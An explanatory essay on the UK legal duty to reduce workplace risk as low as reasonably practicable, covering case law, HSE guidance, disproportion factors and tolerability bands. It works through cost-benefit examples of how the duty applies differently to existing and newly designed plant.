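# Existing installations and new design under the UK duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable

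## The duty to do what is reasonably practicable

British health and safety law usually sets a general standard rather than telling an employer which precautions to install. Anyone whose work creates a risk must reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable" (which lawyers shorten to SFAIRP). In practice that means adding precautions until the next one would cost far more than the extra safety could justify. The standard applies to risks of every size, from a shop's stepladder to a North Sea oil platform. Engineers and inspectors prefer the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main regulator of workplace safety in Great Britain, treats the two as one test.

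Because the test takes cost into account, it can give different results for two installations with the same hazard. Moving a wall on a drawing costs almost nothing, while moving the same wall in a working refinery may mean shutting the refinery. HSE accepts that operators may not have to bring older plant up to modern standards, which can save chemical works and railways a great deal of money. The extent of this allowance depends on the test of reasonable practicability. AI developers now face a similar question when a new safeguard becomes available after a model has gone into service.

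### The Act and the burden of proof

Section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires employers to protect the health, safety and welfare of their employees at work, so far as is reasonably practicable. This includes providing and maintaining safe plant and safe systems of work. Section 3 extends the duty to anyone else the business might harm, such as the neighbours of a fuel depot or the passengers on a train. HSE calls anyone with these duties a "dutyholder".

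The duty to maintain safe plant lasts as long as the plant does. Neither section has a separate rule for old equipment, either. The operator of a platform from the 1970s and the designer of next year's platform work under the same words, so if the law asks less of the operator, it can only be because "reasonably practicable" gives a different answer on the older platform. (Some regulations made under the Act are stricter and leave no room for an argument about cost.)

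Breaching the duty is a crime. HSE reports more than 300 convictions from its prosecutions in 2024/25, and courts can impose unlimited fines and up to two years in prison. Prosecutors normally have to prove every part of an offence, but under section 40 of the Act the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than they did. An operator who turned down a safety measure and kept no record of what it would have cost, or how much risk it would have removed, will find this hard to prove.

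### Weighing risk against sacrifice

The courts had settled the meaning of the phrase 25 years before the Act. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner had died when part of an underground roadway gave way, and the Court of Appeal considered when a mine owner could be excused for leaving a roadway unsupported. The court held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble, and escapes liability only by showing a gross disproportion between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

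The *Edwards* test is deliberately weighted towards safety. It requires a measure unless the costs grossly exceed the benefits, whereas in ordinary cost-benefit analysis a measure goes ahead only if its benefits exceed its costs. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a primer for new inspectors, gives two extreme cases, and real disputes fall between them. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is plainly too much, but spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly not.

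Much then depends on what counts as sacrifice. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains that when HSE compares options for new rules, it includes the cost of installing, running and maintaining a measure, along with any production lost as a direct result. It leaves out the extra cost of a deluxe version where a standard one would do. Savings are deducted, so the comparison is between the "net sacrifice" and the benefits, as HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* puts it for major hazards. What the dutyholder can afford is irrelevant, so a struggling operator and a rich one with identical plants must take the same precautions.

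### Good practice

Inspectors seldom do this calculation. They usually compare a dutyholder's precautions with good practice, the standards of risk control that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law when a dutyholder applies them properly to a relevant case. They find these standards in regulations, Approved Codes of Practice (which have a special status in court), government guidance, and documents from standards bodies and trade associations. HSE assumes that the people who agreed a standard struck the right balance between cost and risk at the time. A dutyholder may use other measures but must show that they control the risk at least as well.

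If good practice calls for a guard over a machine's moving parts, HSE expects the guard to be there however briefly anyone uses the machine. But a few companies that exceed the usual standard do not raise it for everybody, because HSE tells its inspectors not to enforce a stricter practice until HSE has evaluated and recognised it.

HSE expects to revise its view of good practice as knowledge, technology and public concern change. An installation that matched good practice when it opened may therefore fall well short of it today.

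Whether a given practice is *relevant* can itself be disputed. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report to the Prime Minister, describes the British assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. Some inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) objected to the position of its spent fuel pool, citing as good practice a 30-centimetre limit on lifting at Sizewell B, a Suffolk station with a fundamentally different design. One alternative involved a ramp 230 metres long. The regulator eventually accepted the original layout, after much delay and expense. Fingleton thinks this happens often, with the latest plant setting the expectation for the next, dutyholders treating that expectation as compulsory, and requirements climbing with no clear rise in risk. His task was to speed up nuclear building, and this is his side's account. Still, the pattern should worry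 owners of old plant more than designers, since owners cannot redesign a finished building.

### Putting numbers on gross disproportion

Good practice sometimes doesn't cover a case, because the technology is new or a site combines hazards that no standard addresses. The dutyholder then has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it. Common sense is often enough where a measure is cheap and removes a lot of risk, or is expensive and removes little. For harder cases, mostly in high-hazard industries, HSE may look for a cost-benefit analysis, which expresses both the reduction in risk and the sacrifice needed to achieve it in pounds.

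Comparing the cost of a safety measure with the risk it removes requires a monetary value for harm. HSE uses the "value of preventing a fatality", which it set at about £1 million in 2001 prices, borrowing the figure from road safety, and doubled for deaths from cancer. Despite its name, the figure reflects what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, not the value of a particular life. If 100,000 people would each pay £10 to cut their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay £1 million to prevent, on average, one death. HSE has its analysts raise the value each year in line with real income per head. With income growth and inflation since 2001, it would be roughly £2 million today.

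Dividing the cost of a measure by the money value of the harm it prevents gives the disproportion factor. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline operators' association copy of HSE's draft advice, has the rule as a formula. A measure is not worth doing if

costs ÷ benefits > DF

where DF is the factor that counts as gross in that case. The draft has DF starting anywhere above 1 and depending on the circumstances, the size of the risk among them.

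The best-known values for the disproportion factor date from the Sizewell B public inquiry in the 1980s. HSE told the inquiry that, for risks to workers, costs could reach 3 times the benefits before they became grossly disproportionate. For the public, it proposed a factor of 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high. HSE's nuclear inspectors took these values as their starting point, and its major-hazards division adopted similar rules of thumb. In practice, the factors range from just above 1 to about 10.

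Suppose an explosion at a fuel store would kill 50 people, the chance of it is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a new shut-off valve would halve that chance. The valve would prevent 50 × 1/20,000 = 0.0025 deaths a year on average. At £2 million per death prevented, that is worth £5,000 a year. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the operator could refuse to spend more than that. A disproportion factor of 2 raises the limit to £10,000 a year, and a factor of 10 raises it to £50,000.

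So the choice of factor can change the answer fivefold, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on how to choose it. HSE has no formula and judges case by case, expecting a higher factor where the risk is higher. The other inputs are also uncertain. Figures like the 1 in 10,000 in the example come from sparse failure records and engineers' judgement, and could easily be wrong by as much as the factor. HSE therefore wants dutyholders to vary their assumptions and check whether the result still holds, especially when they use the analysis to argue that they need do nothing more.

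A cost-benefit analysis can support a decision, but HSE will not accept one as the sole argument that a risk is ALARP, or as a reason not to follow established good practice. Fingleton wants regulators to be more willing to base decisions on the figures. He found that nuclear dutyholders estimate accident probabilities in detail but argue about cost qualitatively, which lets both dutyholders and regulators drift towards the expensive option.

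### The tolerability bands

If safety measures were expensive enough, weighing their cost against the risk would by itself permit any level of danger. HSE prevents this with its tolerability of risk framework, which it published for nuclear power stations in 1988 and extended to all work in 2001. The framework sorts risks into three bands, and for risks of death HSE gives annual probabilities for the boundaries between them.

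| Band | Yearly risk of death to one person | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity stops unless the dutyholder can lower the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The dutyholder reduces the risk until any further step would be grossly disproportionate, and reviews it periodically |
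| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE does not usually press for more, though any reasonably practicable measure remains a duty |

HSE calls these figures guidelines, and risks rarely reach the upper limits. In 1999/00 the annual death rate was about 1 in 14,600 in mining and quarrying, including offshore oil and gas, and about 1 in 21,400 in construction. Both are far below the limit for workers. These are industry averages, however, and the crew of a particular platform may run a much higher risk. Whether a plant's age alone can count among the "exceptional reasons" is a separate question.

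A site can pose a tiny risk to each of its neighbours and still be capable of killing many of them in one accident. HSE therefore proposed that, for a single major industrial site, an accident that kills 50 or more people should be considered intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit goes back to studies of the industrial installations on Canvey Island in the Thames, whose risk ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. The fuel store in the example, at 1 in 10,000 a year, is at half the limit, but its operator must still work out whether the valve is reasonably practicable.

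Most of the current dispute is about the bottom row of the table. ONR turned the one-in-a-million figure into a radiation target by dividing it by the assumed risk of fatal cancer, 5% per sievert of dose, which gives 0.02 millisieverts a year for anyone living near a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medicine. Fingleton considers the target far too cautious. Defenders answer that it only marks the point at which inspectors stop asking questions. He replies that companies design to it anyway, and that seems to be how companies behave.

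### The guidance and its future

The factors and the bands come from old HSE guidance that is now archived. HSE published its ALARP guidelines for inspectors in 2001 and made minor updates in 2003. In a notice dated 30 June 2025, HSE announced that it was reviewing them and pointed readers to the National Archives for the 2001 texts, including *Reducing risks, protecting people*. It was moving the tolerability framework onto new web pages, with "no intent to change the principles". A more recent account of its regulatory approach states that HSE still relies on the framework, whose principles "have not altered". It adds that the framework, which describes how HSE makes its own decisions, is not guidance for dutyholders.

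The gross disproportion test is less settled. In *Baker v Quantum* (2011) a Supreme Court judge called it "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", since the Act requires only what is reasonably practicable. HSE's guidance kept *Edwards* despite the remark. In November 2025 Fingleton took up the criticism and proposed regulations under the 1974 Act that would require what is proportionate to the level of risk, without the "grossly". He also wanted ministers, rather than regulators, to define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025), written by a solicitor whose firm had lobbied for the change, points out that changing the test would have consequences well beyond nuclear power.

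The government backed all 47 of Fingleton's recommendations on 13 March 2026, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026). It undertook to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, as the law firm Reed Smith noted in *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, and to appoint an expert panel on the nuclear sector's use of the tolerability framework, with a report due by June 2026. A definition could keep the weighting towards safety established in *Edwards* or largely remove it. If the disproportion factor fell close to 1, the operator of the fuel store could stop at £5,000 a year where it might now have to spend £50,000. Owners of old plant would benefit most, because each extra precaution tends to cost them the most.

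## What HSE guidance asks of existing plant and of new plant

HSE tells its inspectors to expect relevant good practice from every dutyholder as a minimum. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) requires new plant to match current good practice, and existing plant to do so "to the extent necessary to satisfy the relevant law".

Existing plant is judged against today's standard, as new plant is, rather than the standard in force when it was built. The law decides how much of today's standard the existing plant must meet. Where a regulation sets an absolute requirement, the plant must meet it in full, whatever its age. Where the duty is SFAIRP, the owner must meet the standard unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

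HSE made the concession more directly in SPC/Permissioning/39, its circular for major-hazards inspectors. A measure that has become good practice on every new plant may still not be reasonably practicable on an existing one, depending on the site, the level of risk and whether the cost is grossly disproportionate. The circular drew on HSE's 2001 principles for inspectors. HSE has since marked it as withdrawn, and the notice names no replacement. People still repeat its wording, as Bampton (2025) did in a talk published by the British Occupational Hygiene Society. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, which the nuclear regulator ONR reissued in October 2025 and does not plan to review until January 2029, is now a safer authority. In it, ONR accepts that bringing an older facility up to modern standards is sometimes not reasonably practicable.

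### One test, different facts

In the earlier fuel store example, a new shut-off valve would prevent harm worth £5,000 a year. Suppose a designer could include the valve for the equivalent of £20,000 a year, while the owner of an identical working store would pay the equivalent of £80,000 a year, because fitting it means emptying tanks and stopping deliveries. The disproportion factor is 4 for the designer and 16 for the owner. If gross disproportion begins at a factor of 10, the designer must fit the valve and the owner need not. The outcomes differ only because the valve costs more to fit to a working store.

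Danish guidance is looser than HSE's on existing plant. The Danish Working Environment Authority's *The ALARP principle in connection with offshore oil and gas operations* (2017) sets no fixed figure for acceptable disproportion and includes whether an operation is existing or new among the factors that affect it. An old Danish platform might therefore get a lower threshold in addition to its higher costs. HSE makes no such allowance. Its rules of thumb raise the threshold as the risk rises, so the operator of an old plant that is more dangerous than a modern one has to spend more per unit of safety before it can stop making improvements.

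HSE expects designers of new plant to start from current good practice and look for further measures beyond it. It suggests that they compare their design with the safety levels that "best practice" designs have achieved. Elsewhere in the same guidance, HSE explains that best practice usually means a standard above the legal minimum. Comparing new designs with best practice seems a likely source of the pattern Fingleton complained of, in which each new plant sets the expectation for the next.

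ONR accepts that a new reactor can sometimes follow a design that is some years old. When reactors are built in series, the last one built can serve as the template for the next if the overall nuclear risk is low, the gap between projects is reasonable and the dutyholder makes a suitable case. The dutyholder does not generally need to reopen settled ALARP arguments, but it must take account of lessons from construction and operation.

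### Reviewing an existing plant

Work on an existing plant starts with a comparison, which HSE expects whenever the owner considers a retrofit, an upgrade or a safety review, and again when a standards body tightens a relevant code. Goose's *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, written for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, also treats new and existing plant differently. New plant must meet all relevant codes "without exception", while owners of existing plant consider new requirements at their periodic safety reviews.

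Put together, the procedure runs roughly like this:

1. Compare the precautions in place with today's good practice, including standards that did not exist when the plant opened.
2. List the gaps.
3. Close each gap, unless the cost of closing it would be grossly disproportionate.
4. For every gap that stays open, look for a partial solution or a different measure that would still reduce the risk.
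5. Record what was done, what was turned down and why.

HSE does not normally accept less protection than current good practice would give, so an owner who wants to leave a shortfall has to argue for an exception. In the withdrawn circular, HSE went further and expected dutyholders to adopt new technology unless they could demonstrate gross disproportion "unequivocally".

Closing every gap against the standard is not always enough. On a site where one accident could kill many people, and where the circumstances fall partly outside the standard, HSE wants the owner to ask what else would reduce the risk and to do whatever is reasonably practicable. This is because, according to the circular, most guidance for onshore industry does not deal adequately with risks to the public, so an owner could meet all of it and still have done too little to protect them.

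Owners are most likely to skip the fourth step. Showing that the full measure costs too much excuses the owner from that measure only, and the hazard remains. Suppose the owner of the fuel store has ruled out the £80,000 valve but could install gas detectors linked to an alarm for £10,000 a year. These would cut the chance of an explosion by a quarter, a benefit worth £2,500 a year. The cost is four times the benefit, which is not grossly disproportionate, so the owner must install them.

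ONR expects the same search. It mentions implementing an option in part, using new technology and taking up other practices as they become available, and it tells inspectors to check that dutyholders have looked. It also wants them to consider the facility's age and its future use. (An operator may argue that the plant will soon close, but ONR accepts this only within narrow limits.)

HSE prefers precautions that remove a hazard or control it at source, with as little reliance as possible on procedures and protective equipment. But the partial measures that are cheap to add to a finished plant tend to be detectors, alarms and procedures. An old plant with every reasonably practicable measure in place may therefore depend more on people reacting correctly than a new plant does, even if their calculated risks are similar.

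### Where the comparison starts

To work out how much a measure would reduce risk, the owner needs a baseline level of risk for comparison. For an existing plant, HSE sets this as "the current situation", which has to mean the plant's real condition. The offshore industry's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (Oil & Gas UK, 2014) warns that generic failure data are unlikely to give a true picture of an ageing installation with known integrity problems. The operator of such an installation should use data from the installation itself or acknowledge the uncertainty.

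The baseline affects which measures an owner must take. If the fuel store already has good protection, each addition removes little risk, so the owner can easily justify refusing it. If corrosion has doubled the chance of an explosion to 1 in 5,000 a year, the limit of what HSE would tolerate for an accident on that scale, the valve is worth £10,000 a year. The ratio of its cost to its benefit drops from 16 to 8, so the owner, who could previously refuse the valve, now has to fit it.

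The operator of an existing platform can weigh the cost of a measure against the risk the platform runs today, but the designers of a new platform have no current risk to use as a baseline. *Application of ALARP to the design of the BP Andrew platform* (Tam, Moros and colleagues, 1996) describes how the designers of a BP oil platform dealt with this. They had to show that the risk was ALARP through the process of design, by comparing the options still open to them. Their concern was the chance that an explosion, smoke or gas would make the temporary refuge, the protected area where a platform's crew shelter in an emergency, unusable.

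BP's safety specialists worked inside the engineering team at the contractor, Brown & Root, and the team used two methods. In one example they designed the platform to withstand the worst case, which gave the lowest possible risk. In the other they calculated the risk of each practicable design and chose the one with the lowest. By the end the estimated chance of losing the refuge was below 4 in 100,000 a year. Some of the changes also made the platform cheaper, so there was no sacrifice to weigh against the reduction in risk. The owner of a finished platform will rarely find such savings, because the money for the structure has already been spent.

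For new plant, the Danish authority suggests beginning with the design that has the lowest overall risk of a major accident. The operator moves to the next safest only if it can show that the first is not reasonably practicable. ONR also looks for a choice of options that "begins with the safest". A designer who follows this advice has to justify each move to a less safe option, whereas the owner of an existing plant starts from today's risk and has to justify not reducing it further.

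When an owner works upwards, the order of the steps can change the answer. Oil & Gas UK describes a choice between a simple, cheap measure and an expensive one that does more. The expensive measure may be reasonably practicable on its own but not once the cheap one is in place. Suppose the valve for the existing fuel store cost £45,000 a year instead of £80,000. Against the original risk its factor is 9, and the owner must fit it. If the owner installs the gas detectors first, the valve can only halve the three-quarters of the risk that remains. It is then worth £3,750 a year, so the factor is 12 and the owner appears not to have to fit it.

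In the circular, HSE said the owner must judge every option, or combination of options, against the same baseline. It would not accept a significantly cheaper option that gave less protection where the better one was reasonably practicable. Oil & Gas UK is less strict and allows other factors, such as how certain each measure's benefit is and whether it prevents accidents or only limits the damage. ONR allows dutyholders to install a simple, quick measure for an early gain, but in its example the more complete option follows later. HSE's rule seems right for measures that an owner could have chosen together. It does not help much where the owner installed the detectors ten years before anyone sold a suitable valve, because by then the detectors are part of the current situation.

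A single installation can also have both existing and new plant. In one of Oil & Gas UK's worked examples, an operator connects a new well to an existing platform 8 kilometres away. The operator must decide whether to fit a subsea isolation valve, which shuts off a pipeline on the seabed if the pipe leaks near the platform. The platform already has a similar pipe without one, and industry practice is mixed. The analysis shows that flames from a leak could at first reach the underside of the crew's refuge and the nearby lifeboats. The operator finds the valve reasonably practicable over the life of the new pipe and fits it, and includes a spare actuator (the part that moves the valve) because a later replacement would cost so much.

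The example ends there, but under HSE's rules the operator should then ask the same question about the older pipe. A leak there may be about as dangerous, but installing the valve would cost more and put divers at risk.

### Why approval does not last

The duty concerns the risk that people face now, so an owner cannot rely on having met every standard when the plant opened. Meeting good practice in 1990 is evidence that the owner balanced cost and risk reasonably at that time. ONR points out that good practice has no legal basis of its own. The regulator uses it as a matter of policy to judge what is reasonably practicable, but only a court can finally decide that.

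HSE's reasons for revising good practice include new knowledge, new technology and a fall in the cost of a precaution. The owner who turned down the £80,000 valve, for example, would have to fit it if the price fell below £50,000, even if nothing at the store had changed.

An operator's decision to reject a safety measure is provisional. HSE describes a continuing duty to keep both the risks and the possible improvements under review, which means "challenging the adequacy of existing measures". The Danish authority warns operators that they may later have to adopt measures they rejected at the design stage. It also expects a new platform to be generally safer than a comparable older one that followed best practice when it was built. This implies some tolerance of the older platform, but only while its operator keeps checking what could be improved. Some technical standards exempt equipment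 already in use, and owners often cite these exemptions.

### Reverse ALARP

Suppose the existing fuel store already has the valve, and it breaks. Replacing it would cost the equivalent of £80,000 a year for a benefit of £5,000. An owner who had never had the valve could refuse to buy one at that price. Can this owner refuse to replace it?

Regulators resist all forms of the argument that engineers call "reverse ALARP", including the claim that a working measure has become too expensive to keep. Oil & Gas UK describes the usual version, in which an operator argues that its installation has only a few years left and that reinstating a failed safety measure would be grossly disproportionate. It tells its members not to use the argument. HSE said in the circular that it would allow dutyholders to relax their precautions only exceptionally, such as when new evidence shows that a substance is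 far less toxic than people had thought, or when the number of people at risk falls significantly.

The argument has some merit. The money spent on the old valve can't be recovered, and £80,000 might prevent more harm elsewhere on the site. Rejecting the argument also means that two identical stores can have different obligations because of their histories. Oil & Gas UK replies that since the operator once installed the measure, it must be good practice to repair or reinstall it. That doesn't quite follow, because companies sometimes install more than good practice requires, and a rule that made them keep the extra measures for ever would discourage them from installing any.

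A large repair bill should not excuse an owner from restoring a precaution, because owners could then profit from neglect by letting precautions decay and citing the repair cost. Taken literally, the rule that the baseline is the current situation would even help such an owner, since the store currently has a broken valve. The cost of maintaining a measure also belongs in the original calculation, so an owner who properly found the valve reasonably practicable has already counted its upkeep.

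Removing a precaution is acceptable when the hazard has gone. In another of Oil & Gas UK's examples, an unmanned platform has a deluge system, which sprays water over equipment in a fire. Its wells now produce more water and less gas than they used to, and the operator has removed some of the equipment but still spends a lot of effort maintaining the whole system. The fire codes set out which areas need deluge, but not how much water the fluid must contain before it can't burn. The operator therefore uses experimental results and checks every stage of production, including start-up, before it decommissions the deluge in the areas that no longer need it. Oil & Gas UK does not count this as reverse ALARP, because good practice for the platform in its current state leads to different safeguards.

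A harder case involves pressure safety valves, which protect equipment from bursting. Crews have to send them ashore for overhaul, and the industry code allows one to six years between overhauls, depending on a valve's record. The operator calculates a maximum interval for each of its many hundreds of valves, so that the remaining risk would justify spending less than £100 to reduce it further. Valves with a poor record get a shorter interval, and those with no record do not get a longer one. As a result, some valves may well go longer between overhauls. Oil & Gas UK accepts this apparent relaxation of a precaution to save money because better-targeted maintenance reduces the risk overall.

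## Why adding a measure later costs more

Fitting the valve to the working fuel store cost four times as much as including it in a new design. Several costs make up the difference, and HSE and ONR let an owner count only some of them. The size of the concession therefore depends partly on how the owner does the accounts.

### Where the extra money goes

Take a chemical plant that could have an automatic system to shut down and empty a reactor before it overheats. Suppose the system costs £100,000 if the designer of a new plant includes it, and £400,000 if the owner of an identical working plant adds it. With invented figures, the two bills might divide like this:

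| Item | New design | Working plant |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| Surveys, design and safety documents | £20,000 | £70,000 |
| Making room | £5,000 | £80,000 |
| Connecting the system to other equipment | £15,000 | £50,000 |
| Profit lost during a five-day shutdown | £0 | £140,000 |
| Total | £100,000 | £400,000 |

The designer of the new plant draws the system along with everything around it. To add the system to a working plant, the owner's engineers first have to survey the plant, because old drawings rarely show every change that maintenance crews have made. They then have to check how the system affects the equipment next to it and revise the safety documents to match.

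Space is scarce on a finished site. A new vessel or valve needs room for itself and for the people who maintain it, and on an oil platform it also needs a structure strong enough to carry it. Some of the most effective precautions, such as a greater distance between a hazard and the control room, are possible only if the owner moves something large.

The new equipment may also not work with the old. A control system from the 1980s may be unable to accept a signal from a modern sensor, so the owner has to pay for an interface or a second system alongside it. A valve that closes quickly can send a pressure surge down pipework too weak to take it. ONR expects dutyholders to consider the new risks that a measure can bring, for example by operating when it shouldn't. If an old plant is hard to restart safely, every false alarm that shuts it down cancels some of the reduction in risk.

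Keeping an existing pipeline running during a retrofit can add substantially to the cost. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide for its members, works through an example, with fictional costs, of replacing 300 metres of rural pipeline with thicker-walled pipe. The new pipe costs £2,500 a metre to lay, or £750,000, and a temporary diversion costs another £250,000. The total is 24.9 times the benefit, far above the factor of 10 that UKOPA recommends. Leaving out the diversion would lower the ratio only to about 19, because the operator would still be paying for a second pipe to replace a working one. An operator designing the line from scratch would pay at most the difference in price between thick and thin pipe.

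The operator could instead lay protective slabs over the existing pipe for £375,000. The slabs would remove 86% of the risk, compared with 93% for the new pipe, and their cost-to-benefit ratio is 10.1. UKOPA calls this borderline and wants the operator to check that every assumption errs on the side of safety before rejecting the slabs.

Retrofitting also endangers the people who do it. Welders and scaffolders may have to work beside running plant, or hurry to finish before a shutdown ends. This risk reduces the measure's benefit, so it isn't included in the costs above.

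### What the owner may count

HSE lets an owner count the cost of installing, running and maintaining a measure, and of training people to use it, according to a draft checklist that survives in UKOPA's copy. HSE accepts the profit lost during a shutdown only if the owner shuts the plant solely to install the measure. ONR applies the same rule to power stations. If the work lengthens an outage that would have happened anyway, the operator may count only the extra days.

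Doing the work during a planned maintenance shutdown can greatly reduce the cost. The reactor plant loses £28,000 for each day it stands idle, so a five-day stoppage loses £140,000. If the work adds only one day to a planned shutdown, the lost profit falls to £28,000 and the total cost to £288,000. HSE leaves it to the owner to look into the timing. Owners who rely heavily on lost production to refuse a measure should show that using planned downtime would not change the decision. An owner with a good reason to refuse this year may therefore have to do the work at the next overhaul.

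Stopping some plants only delays their output. Oil left in the ground while a crew works on the platform is still there afterwards, so HSE doesn't treat it as lost. The operator may count only the interest on the delayed income, plus extra running costs during the work and at the end of the field's life. Suppose stopping a platform with ten years left delays £140,000 of profit until the end of its life. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, the operator may count about £41,000 for the delay. But if a measure slows production permanently, the owner may count that loss for as long as it lasts.

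A shutdown is also a convenient time to replace other equipment, so owners may be tempted to count ordinary renewal as a safety cost. HSE allows only costs that are necessary for the measure and relate to it alone. An owner who replaces an entire ageing control system to connect one sensor can't count the whole cost against the sensor unless the sensor won't work without the new system. Inspectors have had some means of checking such claims. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn note on major chemical sites, refers to two databases that HSE commissioned, one of possible safety measures and one of their costs.

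Only the dutyholder's own sacrifice counts. If a fuel depot closes for a month and the local airport must bring fuel from further away, the depot may count its own lost profit but not the airport's expense. ONR applies this even to neighbouring nuclear sites, unless the same company operates both. The duty falls on the dutyholder, and *Edwards* weighs the risk against what the dutyholder must give up to avert it, though an economist might count the airport's loss too. The rule probably favours safety more on old plant than on new, since closing a working depot disrupts customers and building a new one does not.

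Although an owner's ability to pay is irrelevant, ONR accepts that the difficulty of finding the means, and of deciding which improvements should come first, can sometimes count as part of the "time" or "trouble". That might justify doing the work in stages, but it can't justify never doing it, because the rule on affordability would then have no effect.

### The same measure at two prices

Suppose the reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill ten workers, and the shutdown system would remove 90% of that risk. It would prevent 10 × 1/10,000 × 0.9 = 0.0009 deaths a year, which is worth £1,800 a year at £2 million per death prevented. Assume the new and existing plants will both run for another 40 years, so that the retrofit is not worth less because the existing plant has fewer years left.

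Forty years at £1,800 would be £72,000, but analysts give later benefits less weight, because people generally prefer to have benefits sooner. HSE starts from the Treasury's discount rate of 3.5% a year. It also expects the value of preventing a death to rise by about 2% a year as incomes grow, so the effective rate for safety benefits is only 1.5%. At that rate the system is worth

£1,800 × (1 − 1.015⁻⁴⁰) ÷ 0.015 ≈ £54,000.

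At the full 3.5% it would be worth about £38,000. (HSE applies lower rates to benefits more than 30 years away, which would raise the £54,000 slightly.)

A cheaper option for the existing plant is to add a separate temperature alarm and train operators to shut the reactor down by hand. This would cost £30,000 and give half the benefit.

| Measure | Cost | Benefit | Cost ÷ benefit | If gross disproportion begins at 3 | If it begins at 10 |
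|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, new plant | £100,000 | £54,000 | 1.9 | Required | Required |
| Full system, existing plant | £400,000 | £54,000 | 7.4 | Not required | Required |
| Alarm, existing plant | £30,000 | £27,000 | 1.1 | Required | Required, unless the full system makes it redundant |

The two plants have different obligations only if gross disproportion begins at a cost-to-benefit ratio between 1.9 and 7.4. If it begins below 1.9, the designer could leave the system out as well, and if it begins above 7.4, the owner has to retrofit it. The usual figures fall on both sides of 7.4. HSE suggested up to 3 for risks to workers at Sizewell, and UKOPA now recommends 10 to its members.

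Even with a threshold of 3, the owner's case for refusing the full system is weaker than the ratio of 7.4 suggests. In its draft checklist, HSE notes that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the ratio exceeds the threshold by less than that factor, HSE does not find the refusal compelling unless the owner has already used the most cautious values. Here the ratio is only about two and a half times the threshold. If the true chance of the accident were three times higher, at about 1 in 3,300 a year, the ratio would be 2.5 and the owner would have to fit the system.

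The example has so far left out the owner's savings, which also count. Suppose the accident would destroy £20 million of plant as well as killing ten people. Preventing it would save the owner £1,800 a year on average, the same as the yearly value of the lives saved. HSE wants future savings discounted at 3.5% or more, and at 3.5% they come to about £38,000 over 40 years. Subtracting this from the cost reduces the ratio from 7.4 to 6.7 for the existing plant, and from 1.9 to 1.1 for the new plant.

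Some owners add the saving to the benefits instead, which would give £400,000 ÷ £92,000, or 4.3, for the same plant and system. HSE recognises that this practice can favour safety, because the disproportion factor then multiplies the value of the owner's property as well as the value of the lives. Two honest analysts using the same figures could therefore disagree about whether a retrofit passes a threshold of 5.

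In its withdrawn circular on major hazards, HSE said that if a measure transfers risk to other people, the added risk should be set against the benefit. Its example was a site that stores a chemical in drums rather than a large tank, which protects the neighbours but exposes the workers who change the drums. The same reasoning should apply to the danger faced by people who install a retrofit.

Ordinary construction risk has little effect on the benefit. If four people worked for a year at the construction industry's 1999/00 death rate of 1 in 21,400, the risk to them would reduce the benefit by less than £400. But if the job meant cutting into live pipework, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion that killed ten people, the risk would reduce the benefit by £20,000. The ratio of cost to benefit would rise to almost 12, and the owner could refuse the system even with a disproportion factor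 of 10. The owner could avoid most of that danger by shutting the plant down first, but would then bear the cost of the shutdown. ONR accepts that a temporary increase in risk can be justified if the operator monitors and controls it, but does not generally accept that a job is safe enough just because it is short.

The method of calculation can matter as much as any of these inputs. In its pipeline examples, UKOPA divides the cost by 40 years and compares it with one year's benefit, without discounting either. Discounting at the 1.5% rate would raise the ratio of cost to benefit for the protective slabs from 10.1 to about 13.5. UKOPA's method therefore makes it harder for an operator to justify refusing a measure whose whole cost comes at the start, as with most retrofits.

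### Whether the concession rewards neglect

Suppose the owner of the existing plant could have included the shutdown system when the plant was built, but left it out to save £100,000. If gross disproportion begins at a factor of 3, the owner now has to spend only £30,000 on the alarm, and is £70,000 better off than an owner who obeyed the law. The alarm removes 45% of the original risk, whereas the shutdown system would have removed 90%, so the workers face five and a half times the risk they should.

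This is the main objection to the concession, and it is a good one. HSE's calculation starts from the current situation, so it does not consider who is to blame for the missing system. The objection loses its force where the factor is high, because an owner who had to meet a factor of 10 would pay £400,000 for having tried to save £100,000. It also applies only to some old plants, because often the measure did not exist or cost too much when the plant was built, or the present owner bought the plant from someone else.

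The reply with the firmest legal support is that the owner was never free to leave the system out. It was reasonably practicable at the design stage because its ratio of 1.9 was below the threshold of 3. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) calls the use of good practice at that stage "essential" to showing that a risk is ALARP. Section 6 of the 1974 Act places duties on those who design, make, import and supply equipment for use at work. The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 apply to a building project from the concept onwards. The Pipelines Safety Regulations 1996 go further for pipelines that could cause a major accident. Before the design is complete, the operator must prepare a document showing, among other things, that its safety management system is adequate to keep the risk of a major accident ALARP.

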